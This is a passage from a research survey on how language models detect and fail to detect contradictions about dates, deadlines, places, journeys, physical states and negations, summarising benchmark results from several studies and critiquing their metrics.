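A model can also contradict itself about the order of two events. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of questions, such as whether a couple married before they moved to Maine and whether they married after. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself.

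Kim and Hwang's remedy is to have the model first write a counterfactual question, usually by changing "before" to "after" or the reverse. The model answers that question, then takes both the question and its answer into account when answering the original. It does not have to reverse the counterfactual answer, because that answer may be wrong. Results were worse when Kim and Hwang reversed it mechanically.

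On one set of 448 questions, the share of pairs with at least one wrong answer changed as follows:

| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.6% | 50.0% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.7% | 31.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.6% | 29.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% |

Kim and Hwang call this measure inconsistency, but it counts some pairs of answers that are consistent with each other. If the couple married before they moved, a model that answers no when asked whether they married before moving, and yes when asked whether they married after, gets the order wrong without contradicting itself.

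GPT-4o failed on a pair either by contradicting itself, accepting both orders or rejecting both, or by being consistent but wrong. A self-contradiction produces one wrong answer, and a consistent error produces two. With plain questions, the model was 86.4% accurate, with 61 wrong answers in 45 of the 224 pairs, so it contradicted itself in 29 pairs and was consistent but wrong in 16. With counterfactual questions, it gave 28 wrong answers in 18 pairs, so it contradicted itself in 8 and was consistent but wrong in 10. The method therefore removed most of the contradictions and some of the other errors.

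Counterfactual questions helped much less with explicit dates. On a test that asks models to compare time expressions, Llama-3-8B scored 68.0% with plain questions, 67.3% with counterfactual questions and 74.0% with step-by-step reasoning. Kim and Hwang conclude that arithmetic is essential when a text gives dates. For a conflict like the one in the graduation example, writing out the calculation would probably help more than asking a counterfactual question.

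### Six questions about one deadline

A worker usually has three months, counting the day the job ended, to bring a claim to a British employment tribunal. A person dismissed on 15 March has until 14 June, though official conciliation can extend the deadline. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) asked models six questions about each of several real cases: when the claim was presented, what the deadline was, the last date on which the claim would have been in time, how many days late it was, whether it was in time, and whether the claimant had complied.

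Four rules connect the answers, whatever the facts of the case:

- The last date on which the claim would have been in time is the deadline.
- The number of days late is the presentation date minus the deadline.
- The claim is in time if the number of days late is zero or less, and otherwise it is not.
- The claimant complied if the claim was in time, and otherwise did not.

If a model's output gives a deadline of 14 June, a presentation date of 20 June and a delay of eight days, it contains a derived conflict, because the dates are six days apart. Giving one date as the deadline and a different date as the last permissible date would be a direct mismatch.

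Zhyrko and colleagues tested seven cases drawn from six judgments, one of which they assessed under two statutes. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each question in a separate request, its answers were incoherent in four of the seven cases. In all four, the answers broke the subtraction rule, and in two they also gave different dates for the deadline and the last permissible day. The model's verdict on whether the claim was in time always matched its own count of days. When it answered all six questions in one request, there were no contradictions in any of the seven cases, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four.

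Seven cases are enough to show that a failure exists and what form it takes, but too few to show how common it is. A model that contradicted itself in a third of all cases would have about a 6% chance of getting through seven without a contradiction. If the format of the request made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. The fall from five correct verdicts to four is a net change of one case, which could easily be chance. Zhyrko and colleagues treat the cases as evidence about types of failure, not rates. The verdict scores are also a poor measure of skill, because only one of the real cases was in time and a model that always answered "late" would have done at least as well.

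More simply, coherent answers can be wrong because the four rules relate the answers to each other and not to the facts. If a model starts the three months from the wrong event, its deadline will be wrong, but it can still subtract correctly and reach a verdict that matches that deadline. In one case, the period ran from the end of a continuing act, and all four models that Zhyrko and colleagues examined chose an end date 206 days away from the tribunal's. Answering in one request may help a model keep its answers consistent with the date it chose, but does not correct that date if it is wrong.

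Sakhawat and colleagues found the same gap in a much larger test. They asked five models to label every pair of events in their 360 texts in both directions, so a model that answered "A before B" should also have answered "B after A". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave clashing labels for 0.3% of the pairs it answered both ways, compared with 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. Yet 24.7% of DeepSeek's labels disagreed with the annotators'. When a program changed the models' answers as little as possible to make each timeline consistent, accuracy on the labels the models had given rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. The annotators also made errors, as the 32 impossible sets show, but leaving those texts out did not change the ranking of the models.

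### Leaving the calculation to a program

Because code can do date arithmetic exactly, Zhyrko and colleagues also built a system in which a model only extracts the dates from a judgment and code computes the deadline. Given dates that people had verified, the code reproduced six of the seven rulings. To test the whole system, they moved the dismissal date in each case day by day across the legal limit, which produced 427 versions.

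When a small model called Gemma extracted the dates, the system was right on 90.2% of the versions that both it and the unaided model answered, compared with 61.2% for the unaided model. But it gave no answer for a third of all the versions, usually because it could not identify which date to count from. If those count as errors, it scored 60.4% and the unaided model 64.6%. When it identified the right starting date, it was correct 98.3% of the time.

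An accident in an earlier run by Zhyrko and colleagues showed how models respond to conflicting dates that nobody has asked them to look for. The researchers had changed only the dismissal date, leaving other passages that pointed to the old one, so a judgment might date the dismissal letter to a different month from the dismissal. The system with separate code often declined to answer when the evidence about the dismissal date conflicted. The models that answered directly gave a deadline for every such judgment and did not mention a problem.

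## Places, journeys and physical states that cannot coexist

To tell whether two statements about where a person was conflict, a checker has to compare the times as well as the places. It also has to know where the places are in relation to each other, which writers usually leave out because they expect readers to know it.

### One object, overlapping times, separate regions

Two statements contradict each other when they put the same object in two non-overlapping regions at the same time. If Marta was in London at noon on 3 May, she was not in Madrid then.

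"Marta was in London" and "Marta was in England" can both be true at the same moment, because London is part of England. Regions can also overlap without one containing the other. Istanbul lies partly in Europe and partly in Asia, so a person there may be on either continent, but not on both while standing in one street. A checker needs a background premise about geography to tell which place names exclude each other, because comparing the names is not enough.

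The other conditions can fail too. Marta can be in both London and Paris on Tuesday if neither visit fills the day. A book can be in London and Madrid at noon if the writer means two copies, and a long train can stand in two countries at once.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) examines errors in long stories written by language models. One of its categories covers characters or objects that appear in several places at once, and another includes journeys with two different stated lengths. The journey error can be a direct mismatch, but a character in two places is usually a derived conflict, because the reader has to work out that the scenes happen at the same time.

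### Madrid to Barcelona in two hours

If the times do not overlap, the object must have travelled from one place to the other. The journey is possible only if d/t ≤ v, where d is the distance, t is the time available and v is the top speed of the means of travel.

Suppose a report says that Marta was in Madrid at 9:00 and in Barcelona at 11:00. The drive is about 620 km, so she would have to average 310 km/h. The flight is about 500 km, and an airliner can easily average the required 250 km/h. The two statements therefore conflict if the report says that she drove, but not if it says that she flew. If the report doesn't say how she travelled, we can conclude only that she didn't drive.

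Even by plane, whether Marta could make the trip depends on what the two hours include. The flight takes a little over an hour, which leaves less than an hour for everything else. That is plenty if both times refer to airports, but very tight if she left a hotel in one city and walked into a meeting in the other.

The straight-line distance is the safest test because no route is shorter. If the fastest available vehicle could not cover even that distance in time, the statements conflict whatever route she took. If it could cover the straight-line distance in time but not the road distance, the statements conflict only if she went by road.

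A checker can also raise a false alarm if it subtracts local clock times without adjusting for time zones. London is an hour behind Madrid, so a flight that leaves Madrid at 9:00 and lands in London at 10:20 takes 2 hours 20 minutes and covers the roughly 1,250 km at an average of about 540 km/h. Subtracting the printed times gives only 80 minutes and a misleading average of roughly 940 km/h.

The travel rule converts a distance into a minimum time between two events. Assuming a top speed of 120 km/h, "She drove from Madrid to Barcelona" means that she arrived at least 5 hours 10 minutes after she left, because the drive is about 620 km. A program can add this constraint to a timeline. If the timeline also has her leaving at 9:00 and arriving at 11:00 the same day, the constraints form a negative cycle, which means they cannot all be true.

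### Directions and impossible maps

A compass direction such as "northeast" combines two claims. "A is northeast of B" means that A is farther east than B and also farther north. Places can be ordered from west to east and from south to north, just as events can be ordered in time.

Compass directions combine separately along the north-south and east-west axes. If A is northeast of B and B is northeast of C, then A is northeast of C. If B is instead northwest of C, A is still north of C but could be east or west of it, because A is east of B and B is west of C. A claim that A is southeast of C would then contradict the other two statements, but a claim that A is northeast or northwest of C would be consistent with them.

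Here is a layout that fails on only one axis:

- The school is northeast of the church.
- The church is northwest of the mill.
- The mill is northeast of the school.

All three statements are consistent with a west-to-east order of church, school, mill. But the school must also be north of the church, the church north of the mill, and the mill north of the school. These relations form a cycle, so no map can satisfy all three statements, although any two are compatible.

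Distances can reveal conflicts that directions alone do not. Suppose the mill is 3 km east of the church, the school is 4 km east of the mill, and the school is 5 km east of the church. The directions agree, but the first two distances put the school 7 km east of the church. Around any closed loop, the total distance east must equal the total distance west, and the same is true of north and south.

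Some spatial relations cannot be chained. As *SymboUQ* (2026) notes, A can be near B and B near C without A being near C. Others depend on a point of view. If a woman lies on her back with her head to the north, her left side is to the east. Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, found that models often paired "left" with "west" in this case, as on a map. Such a model would miss the contradiction in a text that puts a lamp both on her left and to the west of her.

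Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models on written descriptions of rooms. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, correctly answered 89% of 56 questions about the positions of objects when the description used fixed directions such as north. It correctly answered 43% of 28 questions when the description used an observer's or object's own left and right. The benchmark includes questions about contradictory descriptions, but Jiang and colleagues report only a combined score for these and three other tasks, such as planning a path. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77%.

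### Measuring whether a model's map holds together

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, used cycles in graphs to measure how often a model contradicts itself about places, dates and family relationships. For 20 places, they asked 380 questions, covering every pair in both orders. Each answer, such as "A is northeast of B", adds one arrow to an east–west graph and one to a north–south graph.

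If the answers are consistent, some ordering of the places makes all the arrows on an axis point the same way. Otherwise, a program looks for a good ordering, based on how many arrows lead to each place, and counts the arrows that point backwards. The inconsistency score divides this count by N(N − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 places. No more than that could need reversing, because if more than half the arrows pointed backwards, the opposite ordering would fit better. A score of 4.2% therefore means that 8 of the 380 answers conflict with the ordering. A model that always called the first place northeast of the second would score 100%, because its two answers about each pair would contradict each other.

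Finding the best ordering is very slow for large graphs, so the program approximates it, and the true inconsistency may be lower than the score. As a check, Lin and colleagues calculated scores with a different method, which moves the places around until they fit the answers as well as possible. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98.

On 20 US cities, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0% on both the east-west and north-south axes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 0% and 1.1%, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 82.2% and 25.5%. Lin and colleagues trace much of the difference between the axes to negative numbers. Longitudes in the United States are negative, and many models misjudged which of two values such as −82 and −91 was farther east, an arithmetic mistake that produced impossible maps.

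Model size alone did not prevent these errors. Qwen3-235B has about 29 times as many parameters as Llama-3-8B but scored about 75% on both axes. By a rough estimate, random answers would score about 80%.

Lin and colleagues also invented a map of 20 places, which no model could have memorised, and described it in three ways. They gave the coordinates of every place, each place's distance and direction from a central one, or the distance and direction from each place to the next. The table shows the inconsistency scores, first for east to west and then for north to south. The last column comes from a separate test with contradictory descriptions.

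| Model | Coordinates | From a central place | Chain | Contradiction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 3.2% | 98.9% |
| o1-mini | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.5%, 0% | 6.3%, 6.3% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 26.7%, 26.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0%, 0% | 4.7%, 3.7% | 72.7%, 72.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5%, 30.1% | 61.7%, 44.0% | 76.2%, 76.9% | 9.5% |

A model given coordinates only has to compare two numbers on each axis, but a model given a chain of distances may first have to add up as many as 19 of them. GPT-4o made no errors with coordinates but performed close to chance with chains, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini handled both well.

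Lin and colleagues describe the results for the invented map as error rates, but they are more likely inconsistency scores. Random guessing would produce wrong answers only half the time on each axis, and several models scored well above 70%.

### 380 chances to object

The test in the last column is closer to what a checker does. Lin and colleagues gave the models a contradictory set of distances and directions, with as many relationships as places. A chain of 20 places has 19 relationships and cannot contain a contradiction, because each relationship fixes the position of the next place. A twentieth relationship closes a loop, and the distances around the loop may not cancel out.

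The prompt asked how one place lay relative to another and told the model to write "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. In a loop, two routes connect any two places, so a model that follows only one of them will get an answer without seeing the conflict. GPT-4o objected only 15.0% of the time when it had a question to answer, and it might have flagged more contradictions if its only task had been to look for them.

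Training in reasoning seems to have helped with detecting contradictions. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning flagged 31.1% of the contradictions, twice as many as GPT-4o, though the two models were about equally inconsistent on chains.

Lin and colleagues report no results for consistent layouts with the same prompt, so their test can't measure false alarms. A model that wrote "INCONSISTENT" every time would score 100%. This probably doesn't explain o4-mini's result, because the model handled consistent chains accurately, but the prompt for those chains did not ask it to flag contradictions.

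The 380 samples may all be questions about a single contradictory map, since 20 places form 380 ordered pairs. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they used one map or 380. If they used only one, the percentages show how often each model noticed the same flaw, and another map might give quite different results.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Since o4-mini already flagged nearly every sample, a reasoning model from 2026 probably would too.

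### Spatial claims about images

A model can have the right facts about places and still fail to use them. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the longitudes and latitudes of the US states. This raised its accuracy on those facts from 27% to 96% but barely changed its inconsistency score for questions about the states' relative positions.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, found a similar gap with images. In one test, the model had to count objects in a picture and then apply changes described in words. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gave the right starting count in 100 of 160 cases when asked for it directly, but got the final count wrong in 50 of those 100. When Zhang and Lu supplied the starting count in words, the model got all 50 right. A larger version, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in only 11 of 96 such cases.

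Their main test includes models from 2026 and, unlike the test with contradictory maps, penalises false alarms. Each item pairs a true claim with a false one about the same image or images, and the two differ by a single edit, such as swapping the two objects. The model labels each claim as supported, contradictory or unknown in a separate request, and scores only if it labels the true claim supported and the false one contradictory. A model that always answered "contradictory" would score zero, and one that chose labels at random would score about 11%.

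| Claims that require | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from the image | 37.9% | 36.8% |
| Two facts combined, as in "A is left of B, which is left of C" | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Facts from different views or moments | 37.1% | 29.0% |
| The result of a described change | 46.0% | 45.4% |

Both models did much worse on claims that required several views or moments than on claims that combined two facts. They did almost as badly on claims that required only one fact, so these results do not establish that comparing views caused the difficulty. The items come from several collections of images, and some images may be harder to read. Zhang and Lu also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the scores do not show the best that these models can do.

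Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, tested whether models could find an impossible object when told there was one. They took two views of the same room and replaced one object in the second view with its image from a third angle, so that it no longer matched the camera's movement. On 615 such pairs, people picked the right object 84.8% of the time and the best model, GPT-5, 34.2% of the time, compared with 7.9% for guessing. GPT-5 did no better with more reasoning effort, scoring 30.2% at the highest setting. Traces of the editing do not explain its successes. When the researchers cut out the object and pasted it back unchanged, GPT-5 picked it only 15.1% of the time, about as often as with the unedited picture.

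### The unplugged telephone

Physical states conflict in much the same way as locations. An event leaves an object in a state that lasts until something changes it. If a later event requires a different state and nothing has changed the object in between, the story is impossible.

*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces TRIP, a test built from such stories. In one, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil, opens a book and hears the telephone ring. The unplugged telephone would have no power to ring, assuming it has no battery and nobody plugged it back in. Neither assumption is certain, so this contradiction is less certain than one in an impossible map.

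Paid workers wrote plausible stories about everyday household events. Other workers then made each story impossible by replacing one sentence with another that was plausible on its own. A system sees both versions and must pick the plausible story, identify the two conflicting sentences in the other one, and name the physical states behind the conflict from a list of 20 attributes. It gets credit for the sentences only if it picked the right story, and for the states only if it also found the right sentences.

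| System | Right story | Also right sentences | Also right states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.5% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Best results in 2021 | 72.9% | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| CGLI (2022) | 94.1% | 77.3% | 28.0% |
| FCGLI-HAR (2023) | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% |
| InstructGPT, given four examples (2023) | 72.6% | 47.9% | 23.9% |

In 2021, the best systems usually picked the right story but rarely found the conflict. When Storks and colleagues trained BERT on all the tasks at once, it picked the right story 78.3% of the time in a preliminary test, but it picked the right story and also found the conflicting sentences only 2.8% of the time. Another model, trained only to choose between stories, reached 97% accuracy. These systems may have learned to recognise the kind of sentence people write to spoil a story, so a high score on choosing the story is poor evidence that a system can find contradictions.

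The later results come from Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*. Their system, FCGLI-HAR, first picks the implausible story and discards the other. It then finds the conflicting sentences and discards the rest before it names the physical states. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 7.1% on the states when each task had a separate prompt, and 23.9% when a single prompt gave the tasks in this order.

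The scores for states may understate the systems' abilities. A system gets no credit if it traces Ann's problem to the telephone's power but labels one attribute wrongly, although an editor would find its report useful.

Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, ran a similar test in Italian and Basque with models from 2024. Each model saw one story at a time, so it could not compare two versions. On the Italian stories, Llama-3.1-70B recognised 220 of 239 implausible stories (92%) and wrongly flagged 25 of 117 plausible ones. It identified the conflicting sentences in 65% of the implausible stories, and both the sentences and the right physical state in 36%.

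Llama-3.1-70B had more trouble when only the order of events was wrong. It found the conflicting sentences in 74% of stories where the writers had replaced a sentence, for example so that water in a running microwave got cold, and in 56% of stories where they had swapped two sentences of a plausible story. No single sentence in a swapped story is odd, so the model has to work out what state each event leaves behind.

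Location was one of the hardest states to identify. Latxa-3.1-70B, the same Llama model with further training in Basque, had the best score for physical states on the Italian stories. It correctly explained 6 of 12 conflicts about temperature and 15 of 35 about whether an object was in pieces, but only 5 of 33 about where something was.

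## Detection rates by type of contradiction

One could test whether checkers miss constraint conflicts more often than explicit negations by planting both in the same documents and comparing recall. The closest existing test is ContraDoc, which Li and colleagues built in 2023. GPT-4 found the numeric contradictions in ContraDoc about as often as the negations, but most of the numeric cases probably needed no calculation. Two newer tests also report scores by type, but one leaves out numbers and the other leaves out negation.

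### GPT-4 on eight types of contradiction

Li and colleagues started with news articles, Wikipedia articles and story summaries. GPT-4 picked out several statements in each document and wrote a contradictory version of each. A program then either added one of these versions to the document or replaced the original statement with it, and kept the results that still read fluently. Two people checked that each document contradicted itself and labelled the contradiction with one or more of eight types. This produced 449 documents with one planted contradiction each, and the researchers added 442 documents without one.

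The scores by type come from a test in which the model was told that the document contained a contradiction and had to pick the five sentences most likely to show it. The model scored a hit if the altered sentence was among the five. Picking sentences at random would score 16%.

| Type | Example | Documents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All donors are 20 to 45 / a donor is 70 | 65 | 58.5% | 87.7% |
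| Negation | Zully donated her kidney / never donated it | 87 | 56.3% | 85.1% |
| Content | She gave it to a stranger / to a close friend | 288 | 43.4% | 74.7% |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are married / Jane is Tom's sister | 25 | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York / in California | 54 | 40.7% | 66.7% |
| Opinion | A doctor praises a project / says it had no impact | 101 | 25.7% | 61.4% |
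| Causal | I slam the door / the door then opens | 36 | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Emotion | Rescuers search worriedly / happily | 86 | 29.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-4 found 57 of the 65 numeric contradictions and 74 of the 87 negations. The difference in detection rates is too small to be meaningful, since two more numeric misses would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 94% for numeric cases, 76% to 91% for negations and 40% to 70% for causal cases. The gap between numeric and causal cases is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

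The categories also overlap. The 449 documents have 742 labels, partly because Li and colleagues kept both labels when two annotators disagreed about the type of contradiction. A contradiction labelled both "numeric" and "negation" counts in both rows, and GPT-4 may have detected it from the negation rather than the number.

Detection rates also varied by document type. GPT-4 found 82.0% of the contradictions in Wikipedia articles and 62.4% of those in stories. Wikipedia articles contain more of the numeric and negation contradictions, and stories contain more of the emotional ones, so the kind of text may explain some of the difference between contradiction types. GPT-4 also found 89.0% of contradictions whose two sides were more than four sentences apart, but only 50.7% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains this odd result.

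### Did the numeric cases need arithmetic?

The 2008 typology put negation and numeric mismatch together in its easier group, and GPT-4's scores fit that. The scores are limited evidence about constraint conflicts, because the way the researchers made ContraDoc's numeric cases suggests that most did not require calculation.

In 178 of the 449 documents, the contradictory sentence was added and the original stayed in place. If the two sentences give different numbers, a reader only has to compare them. In the other 271 documents, the contradictory sentence replaced the original, so it has to conflict with something else in the text. Some of these could be derived conflicts. Suppose an article describes 20 patients, 12 men and 8 women. If the 20 is changed to 30, a reader can find the conflict only by adding 12 and 8. But if the article mentions the 20 patients a second time, the reader can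 find a conflict by comparing the two totals.

Li and colleagues give two examples of the 65 numeric cases. One is the 70-year-old donor, which requires checking a number against a range, and the other is a document that gives two different numbers of patients. Li and colleagues do not say how many cases are of each kind, so the 87.7% is best read as recall for direct mismatches and simple range checks.

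Conflicts about space and physical states appear in ContraDoc under other labels. A road that is in both New York and California is a "factual" case, because the reader has to know that the two states don't overlap. A door that opens after someone slams it is a "causal" case. GPT-4's recall was about 20 points lower for factual cases than for numeric ones, and about 30 points lower for causal cases. This is weak evidence that contradictions are harder to find when they depend on a background premise, because the categories are small and overlap. Some of the causal cases also may not be strict contradictions, since a slammed door, for example, can bounce open.

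### How much help GPT-4 had

The scores by type come from a fairly generous test, in which Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that each document contained a contradiction and allowed it five guesses. They also ran tests with less help and one with more.

| GPT-4's task | Success on contradictory documents |
|---|---|
| Answer only yes or no | 8.0% |
| Answer yes or no, and quote the evidence if yes | 35.6% |
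| Pick five sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70.2% |
| Given one of the two sentences, find the other | 77.2% |

In the first row, any "yes" counts as a success, while in the second the model must also identify the altered sentence. The second row is closer to the situation of an editor who doesn't know whether a document contains an error, and there GPT-4 found about half as many contradictions as in the third. On a subset of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, human readers found and located 26.7% of the contradictions and GPT-4 found 34.7%.

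In the last test, GPT-4 no longer had to search for both sides of the contradiction, yet it still failed in 22.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 failed in 48.4%. The search is therefore not the only difficulty. The last two rows are not strictly comparable, because in one the model gets five guesses at the altered sentence, and in the other it must find the sentence that the altered one contradicts. Li and colleagues do not break down this last test by type, so its results don't show whether numeric cases benefited more than others.

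### GPT-4o on the same documents

In January 2026, Tan and colleagues reran ContraDoc with GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.2-90B, asking for a yes-or-no answer with evidence, as in the second row of the table above. GPT-4o answered yes for 76.3% of the contradictory documents, compared with 39% for GPT-4 in the original test, and quoted the altered sentence in 53.6%, compared with 35.6%. But it also answered yes for 39.9% of the documents without a planted contradiction, compared with about 5% for GPT-4. Much of the gain in recall may therefore come from a greater tendency to answer yes. Some of the extra false alarms may be justified, because the "clean" documents include altered ones that the annotators judged to be consistent.

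Asking GPT-4o to review its answer cut false alarms from 39.9% to 14.4% of clean documents but also lowered recall to 67.0%. Tan and colleagues' own method removes the sentences the model has quoted and asks again until the model finds nothing more. This raised the share of altered sentences found to 63.4%, but the model quoted more than six sentences per document instead of about two. When the model then filtered its own list, the share fell to 57.1% and the list shrank to two or three sentences.

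In another test, the checker received contradictory documents joined in pairs and had to quote both altered sentences. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o never quoted both. It quoted one of them in about 70% of the joined documents, usually in a list of two sentences, so it probably found one contradiction, quoted both sides of it and stopped. With repeated removal and no filter, it quoted both altered sentences in 35.1% of the documents. An editor who corrects the one contradiction a checker reported should therefore run the checker again.

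Tan and colleagues report only overall scores, so their results do not show whether GPT-4o still detected contradictions in numbers and negations more easily than causal ones.

### Contradictions in tax cases

In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) give scores for newer models by type of contradiction. They took short descriptions of taxpayers and added a sentence to each that conflicts with a fact elsewhere in the description. The models had to label each case as sound, missing a fact or contradictory. The table shows how often four reasoning models labelled the altered cases contradictory.

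| Conflict | Cases | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A couple file jointly / file separately | 38 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Marital status | 49 | 83.0% | 78.9% | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| A taxpayer has a child / has no dependents | 21 | 31.7% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 30.2% |

The models did best on the direct mismatch, where a couple has two different filing statuses in the same year. They did worst when the conflict depended on a premise, in this case that the child is a dependent. GPT-5.2, which answered without extended reasoning, found only 6% of those conflicts. The four models called at most 5.5% of the original cases contradictory, so false alarms do not explain the high scores.

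But the premise about dependents is not always true. Under US tax law, a child is a dependent only if they meet tests of age, residence and support, so a taxpayer can have a child and no dependents. Sadowski and Chudziak accept that some of the "misses" were correct. The example of the company with 200 staff, 120 in sales and 95 in support, has the same problem. A model may score low on conflicts that need a premise either because it fails to detect the conflict or because the premise is open to reasonable doubt.

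These models also depended on being asked to look for contradictions. When Sadowski and Chudziak instead asked the same four to calculate the tax, and allowed them to give no answer, the models still gave an answer in at least 85% of the contradictory cases. In most cases it was the answer to the original case, before the contradictory sentence was added.

Sadowski and Chudziak deliberately left out contradictions between numbers because, they argue, a reader who sees two incomes for one person in a description may take the second as an update or an approximation. Their results therefore can't show whether these models find numeric contradictions as easily as contradictions about filing status.

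### How reliably models handle negation

GPT-4 missed about one in seven of ContraDoc's negations, even when allowed five guesses. Studies that test only negation suggest that this weakness isn't limited to that one old model.

In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) tested models on the task closest to checking a text. They gave models a passage and, in separate requests, two claims that differ only in a negation, such as "There is someone jumping" and "There isn't anyone jumping". One claim follows from the passage and the other contradicts it, so a model that gives both the same verdict must be wrong about one. The largest Llama 3 model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, gave opposite verdicts on 79% to 95% of pairs, depending on the language and the source of the passages. A version with 3 billion parameters did so on 49% to 81%. Opposite verdicts can both be wrong,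 so the share of pairs that a model judged correctly may be lower.

Explicit negations may even be slightly harder to detect than other contradictions. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, took 235 true statements from research articles on grammar and made two false versions of each, one of them a plain negation. One statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, take an absolutive subject. Its negation is that they do not, and the other false version is that they all take an ergative subject. GPT-5.2 rejected 89.0% of the negations and 92.3% of the other false statements, a difference of about eight statements.

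GPT-5.2 also rejected 48% of the true statements, so a general tendency to answer "false" inflates both figures. That tendency can't help when the model has to choose between a true statement and a false one, and in that test GPT-5.2 chose correctly 73% to 77% of the time when the false statement was a negation and 78% to 81% when it was not. The differences are small, and Catalán Gris and Gerdes did not test whether the gap in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The model also had to compare each statement with its knowledge of grammar, whereas checking a text for contradictions means comparing one sentence with another.

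More recent models can ignore the word "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the model had correctly answered the same question without "not". The models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%.

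Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four openly available models to see how this happens. In these models, the negation weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the weakening is too slight, the model still answers "Madrid". This explanation fits the finding that the open models in the study repeated their answers more often when they had been confident in them. However, people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, so the repetition rates are not estimates of how often a checker would overlook a negation.

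The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether the same negation appears as a prefix or as the word "not". Recall for negations therefore depends on which negations a test contains, and a model that matches that recall on numeric contradictions may still miss many of them.

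### 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories

*Lost in Stories* includes a larger test, broken down by category, of how well a program called ConStory-Checker finds errors in long stories. The program uses OpenAI's o4-mini to extract suspicious passages for each of five categories of error, then compares the passages in pairs. For each contradiction, it quotes both sides and gives a reason.

For the test, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-235B, write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors.

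| Category | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Recall | Human recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual detail | 148 | 125 | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.068 |
| Characters | 126 | 121 | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.242 |
| Timeline and plot | 147 | 120 | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.203 |
| World and setting | 125 | 114 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Narrative and style | 76 | 70 | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.090 |
| All | 622 | 550 | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.139 |

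The human scores come from the paper's table, whose rows add up to its total. The paper's text gives overall human recall as 17.1%, while the table gives 13.9%. Either figure is a poor guide to what careful readers can do, because the writers finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar each.

ConStory-Checker found timeline errors about as often as factual ones, with a difference of five errors out of 200. Both categories mix different kinds of error, so the similar rates don't show that it finds derived conflicts as easily as direct mismatches. The test also has no category for negation, so it can't compare these two kinds of contradiction directly. "Timeline and plot" covers contradictory dates and durations, but also abandoned subplots and events without a cause. "Factual detail" includes impossible ages and dates as well as changes in a character's name or eye colour.

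Two of the published examples show what these categories can contain. In one, a box of books is labeled "Donations - 1983", but a character says the grandmother gave them away when the character was in middle school, in the late 1970s. ConStory-Checker found this derived conflict. In the other, a narrator has been hitchhiking "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says it has been about six years. ConStory-Checker read the first statement as ten years of hitchhiking and reported a contradiction. But the phrase gives a starting date of about 1990, so the two statements agree if the story takes place around 1996. The report appears under characters, not timeline, although the mistake is in date arithmetic.

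The distance between contradictory passages probably doesn't explain the low recall for narrative and style. When ConStory-Checker reported a contradiction in a date or season, the two passages were on average 29.7% of the story apart, and for geographical contradictions the average was 31.0%. For sudden changes of narrator, which belong to the narrative category, it was only 4.7%. These averages include only the errors the program reported, and it may have missed others that were farther apart.

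### Correcting a count for missed errors

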